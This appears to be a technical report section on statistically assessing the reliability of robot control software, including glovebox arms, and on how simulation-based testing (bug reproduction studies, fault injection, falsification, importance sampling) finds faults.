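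The last figure is more than the old version originally needed, even with the evidence from its record. This is because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met the goal, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. When the claim is this strong, even a small doubt about an update adds a lot of testing.

The same reasoning works when the surroundings change and the software does not. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has operated safely in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. They criticise the usual practice of either keeping all the old evidence or discarding it. In their example, adverse conditions make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse. A thousand clean winter scenarios then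 replace about 120 summer ones. An operator who moves an arm from a cluttered glovebox to a clear one could make the same argument. The argument would fail for a move from a clear glovebox to a cluttered one, which is the case that matters for Sellafield's older cabinets.

Engineers could support the claim that an update is "no worse" by showing that the changed code cannot affect the arm's movements, or by running both versions on the same recorded scenes and examining every difference. Neither is easy for a learned policy, because retraining can change its behaviour in any situation, including ones that nobody recorded.

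### How researchers test learned policies

Robot-learning papers typically report far fewer runs than any of these claims need. *PhAIL* (2026) includes a survey of 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. These papers typically reported 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. Abuelsamen examined 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 stated how many trials a success rate was based on. Of the 113 papers, 98 stated a criterion for success, but no two used the same one.

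*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, shows that a success rate near 50% measured over ten trials is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. The uncertainty falls to about 10 points with 100 trials.

Most of these papers compare policies, which is different from showing that one policy is reliable. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds at a pancake task in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals run from 59% to 96% and from 38% to 86%, so the data leave real doubt about which policy is better. According to Gao and colleagues, researchers would need about 356 trials of each policy to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one with the usual error limits.

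Sequential tests reduce the number of trials needed to compare policies. Researchers check the results as they come in and stop once the difference between the policies is clear. Repeated checks would normally raise the chance of a false result, so the test sets a stricter threshold for stopping. Gao and colleagues describe a test for 10 to 50 trials that reduces the number needed by up to 32% without losing accuracy. Abuelsamen reports a comparison in which a sequential test reduced the number of trials from 80 to 18. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to scores other than success or failure. The reduction is largest when one policy is much better, because a small difference still takes many trials to confirm.

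Some recent evaluations are also blind, so the people who set up and score the trials do not know which policy is running. An evaluator who hopes for a certain result might otherwise place the object slightly more helpfully or score a doubtful grasp as a success. Abuelsamen describes two such designs. The Toyota Research Institute ran 50 trials on hardware and 200 in simulation for each task. In RoboArena, evaluators at seven institutions compare policies double-blind, using more varied rooms and objects than a single laboratory has.

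These experiments are much better than ten trials scored by a policy's own developers, but they still support only modest claims about reliability. Even 50 hardware runs without a failure would show only that the success rate is at least 94%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes to narrow the uncertainty by adding many simulated trials to a few real ones. How much this helps depends on how well the simulator predicts the real robot's behavior.

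More trials can also wear out the robot. The *RoboPSer* team usually ran 50 trials, but cut some experiments to between 10 and 40 to limit wear and heating, and reported the wider intervals. On the real robot, the team trained one controller for each method and tested it repeatedly, so the success rates describe only those controllers. Another controller trained in the same way might do better or worse.

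### A number for an AI component

British regulators and nuclear companies in the 2023 sandbox on the robotic glovebox did not think it possible at present to put a number on an AI component's reliability, according to ONR and the Environment Agency. Participants also felt that such numbers could encourage the wrong behaviour, and they recalled unsuccessful attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, the standard grade for how reliable a safety function must be. They expected rigorous testing to be essential, but thought that testing alone might not support a reliability claim.

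Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence research laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that numerical estimates of software reliability help to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the test British safety law applies. Without an estimate of how often software fails, nobody can tell whether an extra safeguard is worth its cost. Ashmore thought such an estimate was possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

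Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed a method for software that classifies images or other inputs. They divide the possible inputs into small cells whose inputs should all get the same label, and estimate the share of inputs in each cell that the software gets wrong. They weight each share by how often inputs from that cell occur in use, according to the operational profile, and add up the results to get the probability that the software misclassifies a random input. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

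The method uses more information than a count of successes, because it also examines what happens close to each tested input. But the result depends on the operational profile, and nobody has good data on how often each combination of glare, scratches and clutter occurs for a camera in an old glovebox. Any error in the profile causes an error in the result. The result also covers only classification, so it doesn't account for an arm that recognises a pellet correctly and still hits the window.

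The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the evidence needed depends heavily on how strong the claim is. The sandbox group accepted that many hours of industrial use could help justify a robot if the operator claims only a lower level of reliability. A few hundred well-chosen runs can support a claimed failure rate of one in 100, as long as the team can defend the four assumptions. A rate of one in a million would take about three million clean runs, or a prior that nobody can yet justify for a learned policy. The group's caution seems right for claims that strong, but too strict if it also rules out weaker ones. The operator may need only the weaker claim if the containment can withstand anything the arm does to it and the arm cannot cause criticality.

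## Which real faults can a low-fidelity simulation find?

A team that cannot afford 3,000 runs of a physical arm may still be able to run 3,000 simulations. Many robot developers doubt that simulated runs would be worth much, because a simulator leaves out a lot of the friction, bending and sensor noise that affect a real robot. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, describe a common perception that engineers can find a robot's software bugs only in live use. They started with a similar hunch, expecting most real bugs to be impractical to reproduce in simulation.

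A simulator can be less accurate when engineers use it to find faults than when they use it to measure reliability. They can find a fault from a single simulated failure if they can trace it to a mistake in the robot's own code, whereas estimating how often an arm fails requires the simulated arm to fail about as often as the real one. Finding faults this way does require running the robot's code in the simulation, which is called software-in-the-loop simulation. The simulator computes artificial sensor readings, the robot's software responds with motor commands, and the simulator calculates where the robot would go.

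### Thirty-three bugs from Mana

Mana is an experimental robot for rough terrain at LAAS-CNRS, a French research laboratory. Its path-planning software is an academic version of an algorithm that NASA developed for Mars rovers. The software compares a fixed number of curved paths in front of the robot by weighing how difficult the ground is on each path against how close that path would bring it to its destination.

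Sotiropoulos, Guiochet and colleagues (2017), in *Can Robot Navigation Bugs be Found in Simulation?*, read nearly 400 changes to Mana's navigation code and found 33 bug fixes. For each, they recorded the fault, the failure it caused and what a simulator would need to reproduce it. They started with a crude simulator in which the robot had no inertia, the wheels did not interact with the ground and no surface was slippery.

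They judged only one of the 33 bugs impossible to reproduce this way. It involved mechanical vibration while the robot turned on the spot. However, they actually reproduced only 11 bugs, after adding inertia to the simulator. They classed the other 21 as reproducible in theory:

- Eleven were general programming errors, mostly memory leaks, which the researchers left out of scope because programmers have standard tools for finding them.
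- Four were in a function for turning on the spot that no longer existed.
- Three affected the processing of data from a sensor that the simulator did not offer.
- Three affected the error that the planner reports when it is blocked, and involved unrealistic planner settings.

The team reproduced half of the 22 bugs that were not general programming errors. The claim about the other half, apart from the vibration bug, rests on reading the code and talking to an engineer. The team could not do much more, because Mana's developers had not kept every old version of the software or the matching configuration files.

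Seven of the bugs needed no special conditions to appear, while some needed a particular combination of terrain, mission and settings. Their effects varied widely. The robot might spin on the spot for ever, drive in circles until time ran out, fall into a hole, or reach its destination and then report that it was blocked. The simulator's original oracle detected only collisions, so it would have missed most of these failures. Sotiropoulos and colleagues proposed five kinds of check instead:

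- Mission phases: for example, the robot has to line up with its destination at the start.
- Movement limits: speed commands must not jump by more than a set amount.
- Catastrophic events, such as collisions.
- Error reports: the robot has to stop immediately after it reports an error.
- Perception: the robot's map must not contain too large an unknown area.

The 33 bugs in the Mana study came from the software's development history, as LAAS-CNRS's *Software testing of stand-alone systems* confirms. Developers may have noticed some of them in the field and others at their desks. The white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* makes the result sound stronger than it is by stating that the bugs occurred during a field test and that the researchers could reproduce all but one. The study does not show that a crude simulator would catch 32 out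 of 33 failures seen outdoors.

### 228 fixes to an autopilot

Timperley and colleagues studied a larger sample of bugs from ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software that was running in more than a million drones, model planes and other vehicles by 2018. They started with 29,081 code changes and used keywords to pick out 333 likely bug fixes. Two researchers read each one independently, and a third person settled their disagreements. This left 228 bugs, which the team classified by the conditions that trigger them.

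| Condition the bug depends on | Bugs (of 228) |
|---|---|
| Particular physical hardware | 10 |
| Several events at once | 13 |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind | 22 |
| A particular configuration | 81 |

The team concluded that simulation could reproduce most of the bugs but did not give an overall percentage. We can work out a minimum from the table. The first three groups add up to 45 bugs, or fewer if they overlap, so at least 183 bugs (80%) do not depend on hardware, simultaneous events or surroundings. A simulator can also reproduce the configuration bugs, but only if testers happen to choose the right settings.

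Most of the bugs appeared in normal operation, and 205 of them visibly changed how the vehicle behaved. Only six crashed the program or were likely to, so a tester who looked only for program crashes would find very few of the bugs.

These figures have weaknesses too. The two researchers labeled the bugs mainly by reading the code and the developers' descriptions, and they disagreed on more than 150 of about 1,600 labels. For many bugs, the team could not tell whether they were found in the field or in simulation. The sample also includes only bugs that developers fixed, so it would leave out a bug that appears once a month and that nobody can explain. Timperley and colleagues accept that simple bugs may be over-represented because they are easier to report and fix.

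An analysis of 520 faults in the onboard software of 14 NASA space missions, cited by Timperley and colleagues, gives weaker support for the same conclusion. In that analysis, 61% of the faults did not depend on complex conditions such as timing or the order of operations.

### A missing word in the code

One of the ArduPilot bugs shows why crude physics is often enough. Programmers commonly handle commands with a list of cases, one for each command. In ArduPilot's programming language, C++, a case normally ends with the word "break". If a programmer leaves it out, the program carries on into the next case. Somebody had left it out after the case for the parachute command, with the following result:

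1. A user sets up the autopilot with the parachute feature switched on.
2. The copter is disarmed, so its motors should not turn.
3. The user sends the parachute command.
4. The program runs the parachute case, finds no "break" and continues into a motor test.
5. The motor test arms the copter without the user's permission and spins one of the motors.

On a real copter, the propeller could injure somebody standing next to it. The team's testing tool exposed the bug by sending two commands, "disarm" and "parachute", and checking whether the copter was still disarmed afterwards. Nothing in the sequence depends on the air, the copter's weight or the strength of the motor, so a simulator with perfect aerodynamics would not have made the bug easier to find.

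Another bug came from how the software tracked the copter's state. If a user armed a copter that was already armed, nothing seemed to go wrong, but after the user disarmed it, the copter could not be armed again. The tool triggered this bug with the sequence arm, arm, disarm, arm, which a user who tried each command only once would have missed.

Mistakes with units can be just as easy to reproduce. If one program sends a glovebox arm a joint angle of 10 degrees and another program reads the number as radians, the second program commands a turn of 573 degrees. The simulated arm would swing wildly even if the simulator did not model friction, gravity or flexing.

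Many robot bugs arise from how different programs or devices interact. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) identified 364 such bugs in software built on the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for connecting a robot's programs, and analysed 121 of them in detail. Some came from how developers had configured or synchronised the programs. A crude simulator can often reproduce these because it runs the same programs. Others involved the robot's devices or changes in its surroundings, and a simulator will reproduce those only if somebody has modelled the device or the change.

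### Finding bugs that nobody knows about

Reproducing a known bug is much easier than discovering an unknown one. In October 2016 the ExoMars lander crashed on Mars, at a cost of about $350 million. When investigators recreated the circumstances in simulation, the simulated lander crashed too, but by then they knew which circumstances to try. The Mana and ArduPilot researchers had a similar advantage, because they could learn from each bug fix where the fault was and get strong clues about what would trigger it.

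Testers looking for unknown bugs need many different situations and an oracle that can recognise failures nobody has described. Arnold and Alexander (2013), in *Testing Autonomous Robot Control Software Using Procedural Content Generation*, tried this in a two-dimensional simulator. They adapted techniques from video games to generate 500 random maps with routes for the robots to follow. The robot under test was a simulated four-wheeled vehicle with a laser rangefinder, and it used a well-known collision-avoidance method called smoothed nearness diagrams. Up to five other robots drove around without trying to avoid anything.

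The program gave each run a danger score. If two robots came too close, for example, it added ten points and then another point for every second they stayed there. The average score was 61, and Arnold and Alexander looked closely at the three highest:

- 3,064 points: the robot turned a corner and hit another robot that was outside its field of view. It still could not see the other robot after the collision, so it kept pushing against it.
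- 1,574 points: the robot started very close to another one coming the opposite way. It kept switching between passing on the left and on the right, and hit the other robot repeatedly. The designers of the method had intended to cure this kind of dithering.
- 988 points: the robot slowed down because it was near an obstacle, as the method requires. The obstacle was another robot coming towards it, and it could have escaped by driving at full speed.

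Arnold and Alexander considered the last case the most interesting because it exposed a weakness in the method itself. More accurate physics would probably not have changed the result.

They also checked whether the scores were sensible. All ten runs that they sampled from the rest of the top 50 contained an accident or other abnormal behaviour. Of the 227 runs that scored below ten points, they sampled a tenth and found nothing that the program had missed. Because that sample had only 23 runs, up to 12% of the low scores could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. They reported no trials on a physical robot, and the other robots drove into anything in their way, which made collisions more likely than in most real settings.

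*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes fuzzing small drones, which means using a program to send them many unusual inputs. The researchers took six faults that had appeared in simulation and tried to reproduce them in real flights. They succeeded with four, and the other two turned out to be differences between the simulator and reality. Standard testing had missed several of the faults. With only six faults, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of simulated faults that also occur in real flights runs from 22% to 96%.

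### Random fields for a weeding robot

The most direct comparison between simulation and field tests involves Oz, a weeding robot made by the French company Naïo Technologies. Oz is 75 cm long and weighs 120 kg with its tools. It uses a laser scanner to follow rows of vegetables and cameras to find the red stakes at the ends of the rows, where it makes a U-turn.

Naïo's engineers first tried to simulate how the wheels interact with the soil, but the calculations were too slow, so they replaced the wheels with simple cylinders and ignored friction with the ground. They thought the resulting simulator was too unrealistic for serious testing, and mostly used it to run a single mission before each field trial to check that the software could complete one.

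In *The virtual lands of Oz*, Robert and colleagues (2020) tested the same software in 80 randomly generated fields. The fields differed in features such as the number and spacing of rows, the bumpiness of the ground and the alignment of the plants. The team ran the software five times in each field, and the 400 runs took about 24 hours. A run failed if the robot made its U-turn in the wrong number of manoeuvres, weeded rows in the wrong order, hit something, left the field or did not stop after reporting an error.

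The robot failed 192 of the 400 runs, although Naïo had judged the software ready for field trials after its usual simulated mission. The simulator could expose serious faults, but one run was not enough to find them.

Meanwhile Naïo carried out five field sessions, each typically including an hour or two of actual testing. The researchers did not see the field results until they had analysed their own. The two groups then compared their findings.

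| Problem | Simulation | Field sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad U-turns that led to wrong rows and collisions | Yes | Yes |
| Driving into plants after losing track of the row | Yes | Yes |
| Poor alignment at the start of a row | Yes, with a new check | Yes |
| U-turns that took up too much space | Yes | No |
| Seeing one red stake as two | No | Yes |
| Stopping outside the field after skidding | No | Yes |
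| Missing the end of a row | Possibly, in two runs | No, but seen later |
| Stopping late after an error | False alarm | No |
| Going too fast downhill | False alarm | No |

The U-turn problem was by far the most important. It caused most of the failures in the field and was involved in about three-quarters of the failed simulated runs. Naïo's engineers could not trace it to one specific fault, so they rewrote the whole function. They had seen more of its effects in simulation than in the field, such as collisions with the stakes and returns to a row the robot had already weeded.

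When Oz loses sight of a row, its software estimates the direction from the robot's recent movements. Sometimes the estimate is wrong and the robot drives into the plants. In simulation this happened on bumpy ground, which tilted the laser scanner. In the field it also happened at a long gap where plants had not grown. The researchers' simulated fields never had a gap of more than two or three plants, so the simulation missed that situation for a reason unrelated to its physics.

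Simulation was only partly responsible for finding the alignment problem. The researchers had left distance from the plants out of their pass-or-fail criteria. After they learned what had happened in the field, they added a new version of the check, which detected the problem in runs they had already recorded.

The comparison has other limits. Naïo and the researchers did not review all 192 failed runs together, so more of them may have been false alarms. The field software also changed slightly between sessions as engineers patched it. Even so, the simulation found the most important fault and a space problem that nobody had noticed in the field. Naïo confirmed the space problem and changed its instructions to leave the robot more room. The company later replaced the simulator with its own, much lighter one, and now runs a varied set of missions instead of one.

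### Leaves, mud and blurred images

Oz also had two problems in the field that the simulator could not reproduce. The robot sometimes saw one red stake as two because of flaws in its camera images, whereas the simulated images were perfectly sharp, with bright red stakes against plain ground and sky. It also stopped too far outside the field after its wheels skidded, which could not happen in the simulator because the ground had no friction. The researchers thought they could deal with the camera problem by adding disturbances to the simulated images. Skidding is harder to simulate because it requires the detailed wheel model that had been too slow to run.

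Simulated laser scanners can be misleading too. A laser scanner, or lidar, measures distance by timing the reflections of a laser beam. A simple simulator treats the beam as an infinitely thin line that stops at the first surface it hits. A real beam has some width, so part of it can hit a leaf while the rest continues to the ground behind.

Durst, Goodin and colleagues (2011), in *The need for high fidelity robotic sensor models*, measured the effect with Crusher, a large off-road robot vehicle. They drove it manually through an area with small plants, rocks and hay bales, and built a model of the area from the lidar data. They then simulated the lidar along a different path. Crusher's navigation software turned both the real and the simulated data into cost maps, which show how difficult or risky each patch of ground would be to cross. The maps matched on most large, solid surfaces such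 as the ground but differed around vegetation.

A robot that plans its route from such a map could avoid a bush in simulation and drive through it in reality, or the other way round. This matters most where a robot has to tell soft obstacles from hard ones. The inside of a glovebox is mostly solid, but loose cables, hanging gloves, or a scratched window between the sensor and the arm could cause similar problems.

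Finding faults that involve contact also tends to require more accurate physics. A simulator without friction cannot show a pellet slipping out of a gripper, and Mana's vibration bug would not appear in one that models the robot as perfectly rigid.

Timing faults are harder to classify because some depend only on the order in which messages arrive, while others depend on small delays in real processors, radios and motors. A simulator can reproduce the first kind if it delivers the messages in the same order. *HIFuzz* (2023), a paper on testing how people and drones work together, describes a bug that disrupted about one in seven of the team's real take-offs over several months but never appeared in the simulator. At that rate, about 20 real take-offs would give a 95% chance of seeing the bug. More simulated take-offs would not have revealed it if the simulator did not reproduce the delay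 or other condition that triggered it.

### False alarms and false passes

A low-fidelity simulator can also produce failures that would never happen on the real robot. In some of the Oz runs, the robot kept driving after it had reported an error. This happened with three different kinds of error but not every time, so the researchers suspected a timing fault in the robot's software. The fault turned out to be in the scripts that ran the simulation.

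The robot also appeared to speed up too much on downhill slopes, because the simulator left out engine braking. The researchers switched off the speed check to get rid of these false alarms. This was sensible, but it meant they could not detect a real speeding fault in the remaining runs.

Engineers have to investigate each suspicious run to find out whether it is a false alarm. If there are too many false alarms, they may start to dismiss real failures as quirks of the simulator. They may also change working software to suit the simulator and make the real robot worse. To guard against these mistakes, they can require an explanation of the failure in terms of the robot's own code before changing it, or repeat the situation on the real robot when that is safe.

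The opposite error is a false pass, where the software is faulty but the oracle accepts the run. *RoboBugBench* (2026) is a benchmark for AI and other tools that repair robot software automatically. It grades repairs entirely in simulation, partly because of the Mana result. The researchers wrote counterfeit repairs for 11 of its 33 bugs, and the oracle accepted counterfeits. They therefore caution that a tool's score does not measure how many bugs it has correctly fixed. They have not tested whether a repair that passes in simulation would pass on a physical robot.

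### A bug and a broken brake

"Physical fault" can mean either a defect that people first noticed in physical trials or a hardware breakdown. The Fukushima arm had one of each, with much the same effect. On the mock-up, a software bug sometimes kept a joint from moving, and a jammed brake later did the same beside the reactor.

A simulator that ran the arm's original control software might have exposed the bug. It would not have predicted the broken brake, because a simulated brake works perfectly unless somebody programs it to fail. Studies like those of Mana and ArduPilot cover software bugs, so they provide very little evidence about how well simulation predicts hardware failures.

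Engineers can still use a simulator to study how a robot responds to a breakdown. They do this by fault injection, which means deliberately adding a fault to see what happens. For example, they could test a glovebox arm's response to a stuck joint as follows:

1. Simulate a normal movement and record the arm's path.
2. Start the same movement again, but at a chosen moment make the simulator ignore all commands to one joint and hold its angle fixed.
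3. Let the robot's software keep controlling the other joints, which now carry the arm away from its planned path.
4. Check whether the software detects the difference between the commanded angle and the measured one, and whether it stops the arm before it touches the containment.
5. Repeat the test with other joints and at other moments.

If a joint sticks briefly when it should have turned 10 degrees, a tool tip 0.5 m from the joint will be about 87 mm from where it should be. If the planned path clears the mounting frame by only 10 mm, an error of that size could make the tool hit the frame.

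To simulate a lost sensor, engineers have to decide how it fails. It might send nothing, keep repeating its last reading, or send believable but wrong readings. Software that checks for missing messages would catch the first failure but could easily miss the others. For instance, if a joint's angle sensor freezes while the joint keeps moving, the controller may keep driving the joint because the reading never reaches the target angle.

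Simulated tests that inject faults often do not need very accurate physics, because they mainly check how the software reacts. They do not show how often joints stick or sensors fail, which engineers have to learn from real hardware. The injected fault may also be simpler than a real one. In Zhang and colleagues' radiation test, one joint lost accuracy hours before another joint's sensor failed. A test that injected only a sudden, complete failure would not show how the software handles that gradual loss of accuracy.

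Ten of the ArduPilot bugs appeared only while the vehicle was handling or recovering from a failure, which is a good reason to include failures in simulated tests. Timperley and colleagues proposed adding sensor failures, unresponsive motors and lost radio contact to their testing tool, but the first version did not include them. Simulators may be less trustworthy in these situations, however. In the 2026 drone study, the two faults that did not carry over to real flights involved the drone's failsafe behaviour and its geofence, a virtual boundary that it should not cross.

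### Why developers hold back

Most robot developers already do some testing in simulation. For *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020), Afzal, Katz and colleagues surveyed 82 robot developers in November 2019 and found that about 85% had used simulation for testing. About 60% of those had also tried to automate the tests. The figures are probably higher than among all robot developers, because the team recruited through robotics forums and mailing lists, and everyone who completed the survey had used a simulator before.

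The researchers identified ten obstacles from the developers' answers. Three affect simulation in general:

- The simulated robot does not behave enough like the real one.
- Simulators take a lot of time and skill to set up.
- No single simulator has all the features that a developer needs.

Three more affect testing:

- The same test can give different results when a developer repeats it.
- Building realistic scenes and situations takes a lot of work.
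- Detailed simulations need expensive computers.

The last four affect automated testing:

- Many simulators do not let a script start and control them without a screen.
- They are difficult to run on the servers that check each new version of the software.
- They crash or get out of step with the software under test.
- Their programming interfaces change or lack good documentation.

Only one of the ten is directly about realism. When the researchers asked 28 developers why they had decided against simulation for a project, 15 mentioned poor realism and 15 mentioned a lack of time or resources. Naïo had both problems. Its engineers distrusted the simplified physics, and their simulator once stopped working altogether because of an update to Gazebo, the software it was built on.

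Inconsistent results make faults harder to find. One developer in the survey wanted identical starting conditions to produce "absolutely identical results". In Oz, however, 23 of the 80 simulated fields produced both passes and failures over five runs. A developer who ran each of those fields only once could have missed the failure, or seen it and then been unable to reproduce it.

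## How should simulated runs be varied and repeated to find faults?

A developer with time for 400 simulated runs has to divide them between new conditions and repeats of old ones. New conditions can trigger faults that the old ones never would, and repeats are needed to catch intermittent failures. Researchers testing the Oz weeding robot did both, running each random field five times.

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers on robot testing, divides a test case into the state before the run, the inputs, the expected outcome and the state afterwards. Developers can vary anything in the first two. For a glovebox arm, that includes its starting pose, its map of the cabinet, the pellet's position and weight, the lighting and the delay in the camera signal. The ranges of all these quantities make up the parameter space, and each full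 set of values is one point in it.

### From one run to 150

A nominal run, with every parameter at its usual value, tests one point in the parameter space. If the simulator always gives the same result for the same point, a developer learns no more from 150 nominal runs than from one. The nominal point is also a poor place to look for faults, because developers have usually adjusted the software until it works there.

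If the developer picks points at random instead, each run has a 2% chance of failing. The chance that at least one of *n* runs fails is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 64% for 50 runs and 95% for 150.

Random sampling is much less likely to find a failure that needs several unusual conditions at once. Suppose the arm hits its mounting frame only when the pellet is in one particular tenth of its possible positions and the load, joint stiffness and camera delay are each in the top tenth of their ranges. Only one in 10,000 possible combinations meets all four conditions. A set of 150 random runs has a 1.5% chance of including one, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 runs.

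A grid may do no better. With five evenly spaced values for each of the four quantities, it needs 625 runs. If the bad pellet positions lie between 55% and 65% of the way along the range, all 625 runs miss them, because the grid only tests 50% and 75%, and repeating it cannot help. Eleven values for each quantity would find the failure but require 14,641 runs. Developers also do not know in advance which quantities matter. If they vary ten and only four matter, the finer grid needs 26 billion runs. Random sampling still needs about 30,000, because the irrelevant quantities do not change the share of points that fail.

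Stratified sampling combines the two approaches. The developer divides the space into equal parts, called strata, and picks a random point in each. If failures occupy 2% of the space, sampling 50 strata gives at least a 64% chance of finding one, which is the chance with 50 plain random points. The chance rises to 75% if the failures fill half of each of two strata, and to 100% if they fill exactly one stratum. The method suits a few important quantities, because dividing each of just four quantities into ten bands already makes 10,000 strata.

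### Covering different situations

Situation coverage applies the same idea to whole situations, such as driving near a parked car or making a long journey. Developers define kinds of situation and measure what share of them their tests include.

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, tried this on a simple simulated car that had to find a target on a road map without crashing or leaving its lane. They described each map by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the last junction to the target. Six levels for each distance gave 216 cells. Their program then worked as follows:

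1. Generate a random map.
2. Work out which cell it belongs to.
3. If that cell is empty, run the car on the map. If an earlier map has filled it, throw the new map away.
4. Stop after 20,000 maps.

The researchers had added faults to the car's software, such as halving the range at which it could detect road markings. They ran each chosen map once for each of seven faults. For comparison, they gave the same computing time to a program that ran every random map it generated.

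| | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled, out of 216 | about 170 | about 78 |
| Faults found, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average faults exposed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that exposed all seven | 27% | 20% |

Guided testing covered more than twice as many cells but found no extra faults. Hawkins and Alexander had chosen seven faults that were easy to trigger, because harder ones would have been hidden by the accidents that the car's own immature software caused. About a third of runs had an accident even without an added fault. The biggest difference in how often faults were exposed was for two that appeared only when the car overtook. Guided testing exposed these in 16 percentage points more of its runs, probably because its maps had longer journeys with more overtaking.

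The result also depends on how well the cells satisfy Gaudel's uniformity hypothesis, that the software behaves the same way throughout each cell. Three distances to a target are a poor guide to whether a car can overtake, so two maps in the same cell could easily expose different faults. The researchers still expect coverage to help with mature software, whose remaining faults tend to appear only when several conditions occur together.

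### Searching for the smallest margin

Falsification uses how close each run came to failing to choose the next run, which random and coverage-guided testing do not. In its simplest form, a program takes an ordinary scenario, changes it slightly and runs it again. If the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle has shrunk, the program keeps the change. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries another. It continues until the robot fails or the time runs out.

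In the example with four unusual conditions, if the arm's clearance shrinks steadily as each condition gets worse, a search that adjusts one quantity at a time, in ten steps each, could reach the failure in about 40 runs instead of 30,000. If the clearance stays the same until all four conditions coincide, it gives no indication of which changes lead toward the failure, and the search does no better than chance.

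*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of falsification on ANYmal, a four-legged robot that ANYbotics makes for inspecting industrial sites. The tool, Surrealist, came from earlier work on drones. It started with five simple scenarios in which the robot had to walk 10 m past boxes, cylinders or walls, then moved, resized and rotated the obstacles to bring the robot closer to them.

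This produced 429 tests for one experimental navigation program, which completed only 40.3% of them. In another 42.2%, a separate safety function stopped the robot because it was about to hit something. The program did well in wide gaps but poorly in those under 1.5 m. It either entered too aggressively and triggered a safety stop, or did not enter a gap that was wide enough and ran out of time searching for another route.

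A second experimental program completed 71.2% of the same tests. That comparison favours the second program, because the search had targeted weaknesses in the first. The researchers therefore ran a new search against the second program, which completed 68.3% of the resulting 422 tests and so still seems clearly better than the first. In one of the five scenarios, however, it did better on the new tests (89.8%) than on the old ones (69.2%), so searching for small distances to obstacles does not always produce more failures. It is also an indirect way to find timeouts, since a robot that does not enter a gap may time out while staying well away from every obstacle.

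ANYbotics then used the tool for six months on its current navigation software and four candidates for the next release. Those results are confidential, so the evidence from this period is a survey of eight ANYbotics engineers. All eight rated the tool effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, but only three had used it.

### The likeliest way to fail

Falsification may find a failure that needs an absurd run of bad luck. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable one. It suits disturbances that arise during a run, such as sensor noise, delayed messages or a person's next step. In an ordinary simulation, the computer draws each disturbance at random from a known probability distribution. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm chooses them:

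1. At each time step, the algorithm picks a disturbance, and the simulator applies it.
2. The algorithm loses points for each disturbance, and loses more for unlikely ones. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the disturbance's probability.
3. At the end of the run, the algorithm gains a large bonus if the robot failed. If the robot did not fail, the algorithm loses points according to how far the robot was from failing.
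4. Over many runs, the algorithm learns which sequences score best.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so with a large enough bonus, the most likely sequence that ends in failure gets the highest score. Suppose a glovebox arm hits its frame if one sensor reading is off by five standard deviations, or if four readings in a row are off by 1.5 standard deviations in the same direction. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the four small errors are about 3,000 times as likely as one large error and three perfect readings, so an engineer should probably deal with the small errors first.

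The ranking is only as accurate as the probabilities used to produce it. Errors in a real sensor are often not independent. A poorly calibrated sensor may be wrong in the same direction all day, which would make the four small errors far more likely still. The algorithm may also settle on a fairly likely failure and miss a more likely one.

### Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

None of these searches measures how often a robot will fail in use. ANYmal's first program failed in about 60% of its tests because the tool had made them difficult. The figure would be far lower in an ordinary corridor. Similarly, the likeliest sequence of disturbances is one of many that may cause a failure, so its probability is not the total probability of failure.

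To estimate how often a robot will fail in use, developers need to know how often each condition occurs there and correct for any condition they test more often. Suppose one job in ten in the glovebox involves a scratched window, and a team runs 50 simulations with a scratched window and 50 with a clear one. If ten of the first group fail and none of the second, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0%, or 2%. Dividing all failures by all runs would give 10%.

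Importance sampling extends this correction to rare combinations. The developer samples the dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then weights each failure by its real probability divided by its probability in the altered sampling. For example, the arm described earlier fails only when four conditions coincide. If each condition occurs independently in one job out of ten, all four coincide in one job out of 10,000, and plain random sampling would need about a million runs to produce 100 failures. If the developer instead makes each condition occur in half of the simulated runs, all four coincide in one run out of 16, so 1,600 runs would produce about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁴, or 0.0016. The weights of 100 failures add up to 0.16, and dividing by 1,600 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000.

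The developer has to know roughly where the failures are before choosing what to sample more often. Falsification or adaptive stress testing can help find them. But if the robot also fails in a way that the altered sampling almost never produces, the estimate will usually be too low, and the results may not show the problem. The estimate also describes the simulated robot, so any error in the simulator carries over to the estimate.

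### The same test can pass and fail

Programmers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others though neither the test nor the software has changed. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin distinguish two causes in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Some randomness is deliberate, such as simulated sensor noise or drivers who sometimes change lanes, and developers can reproduce it by fixing the random seed. The rest is unintended and harder to control.

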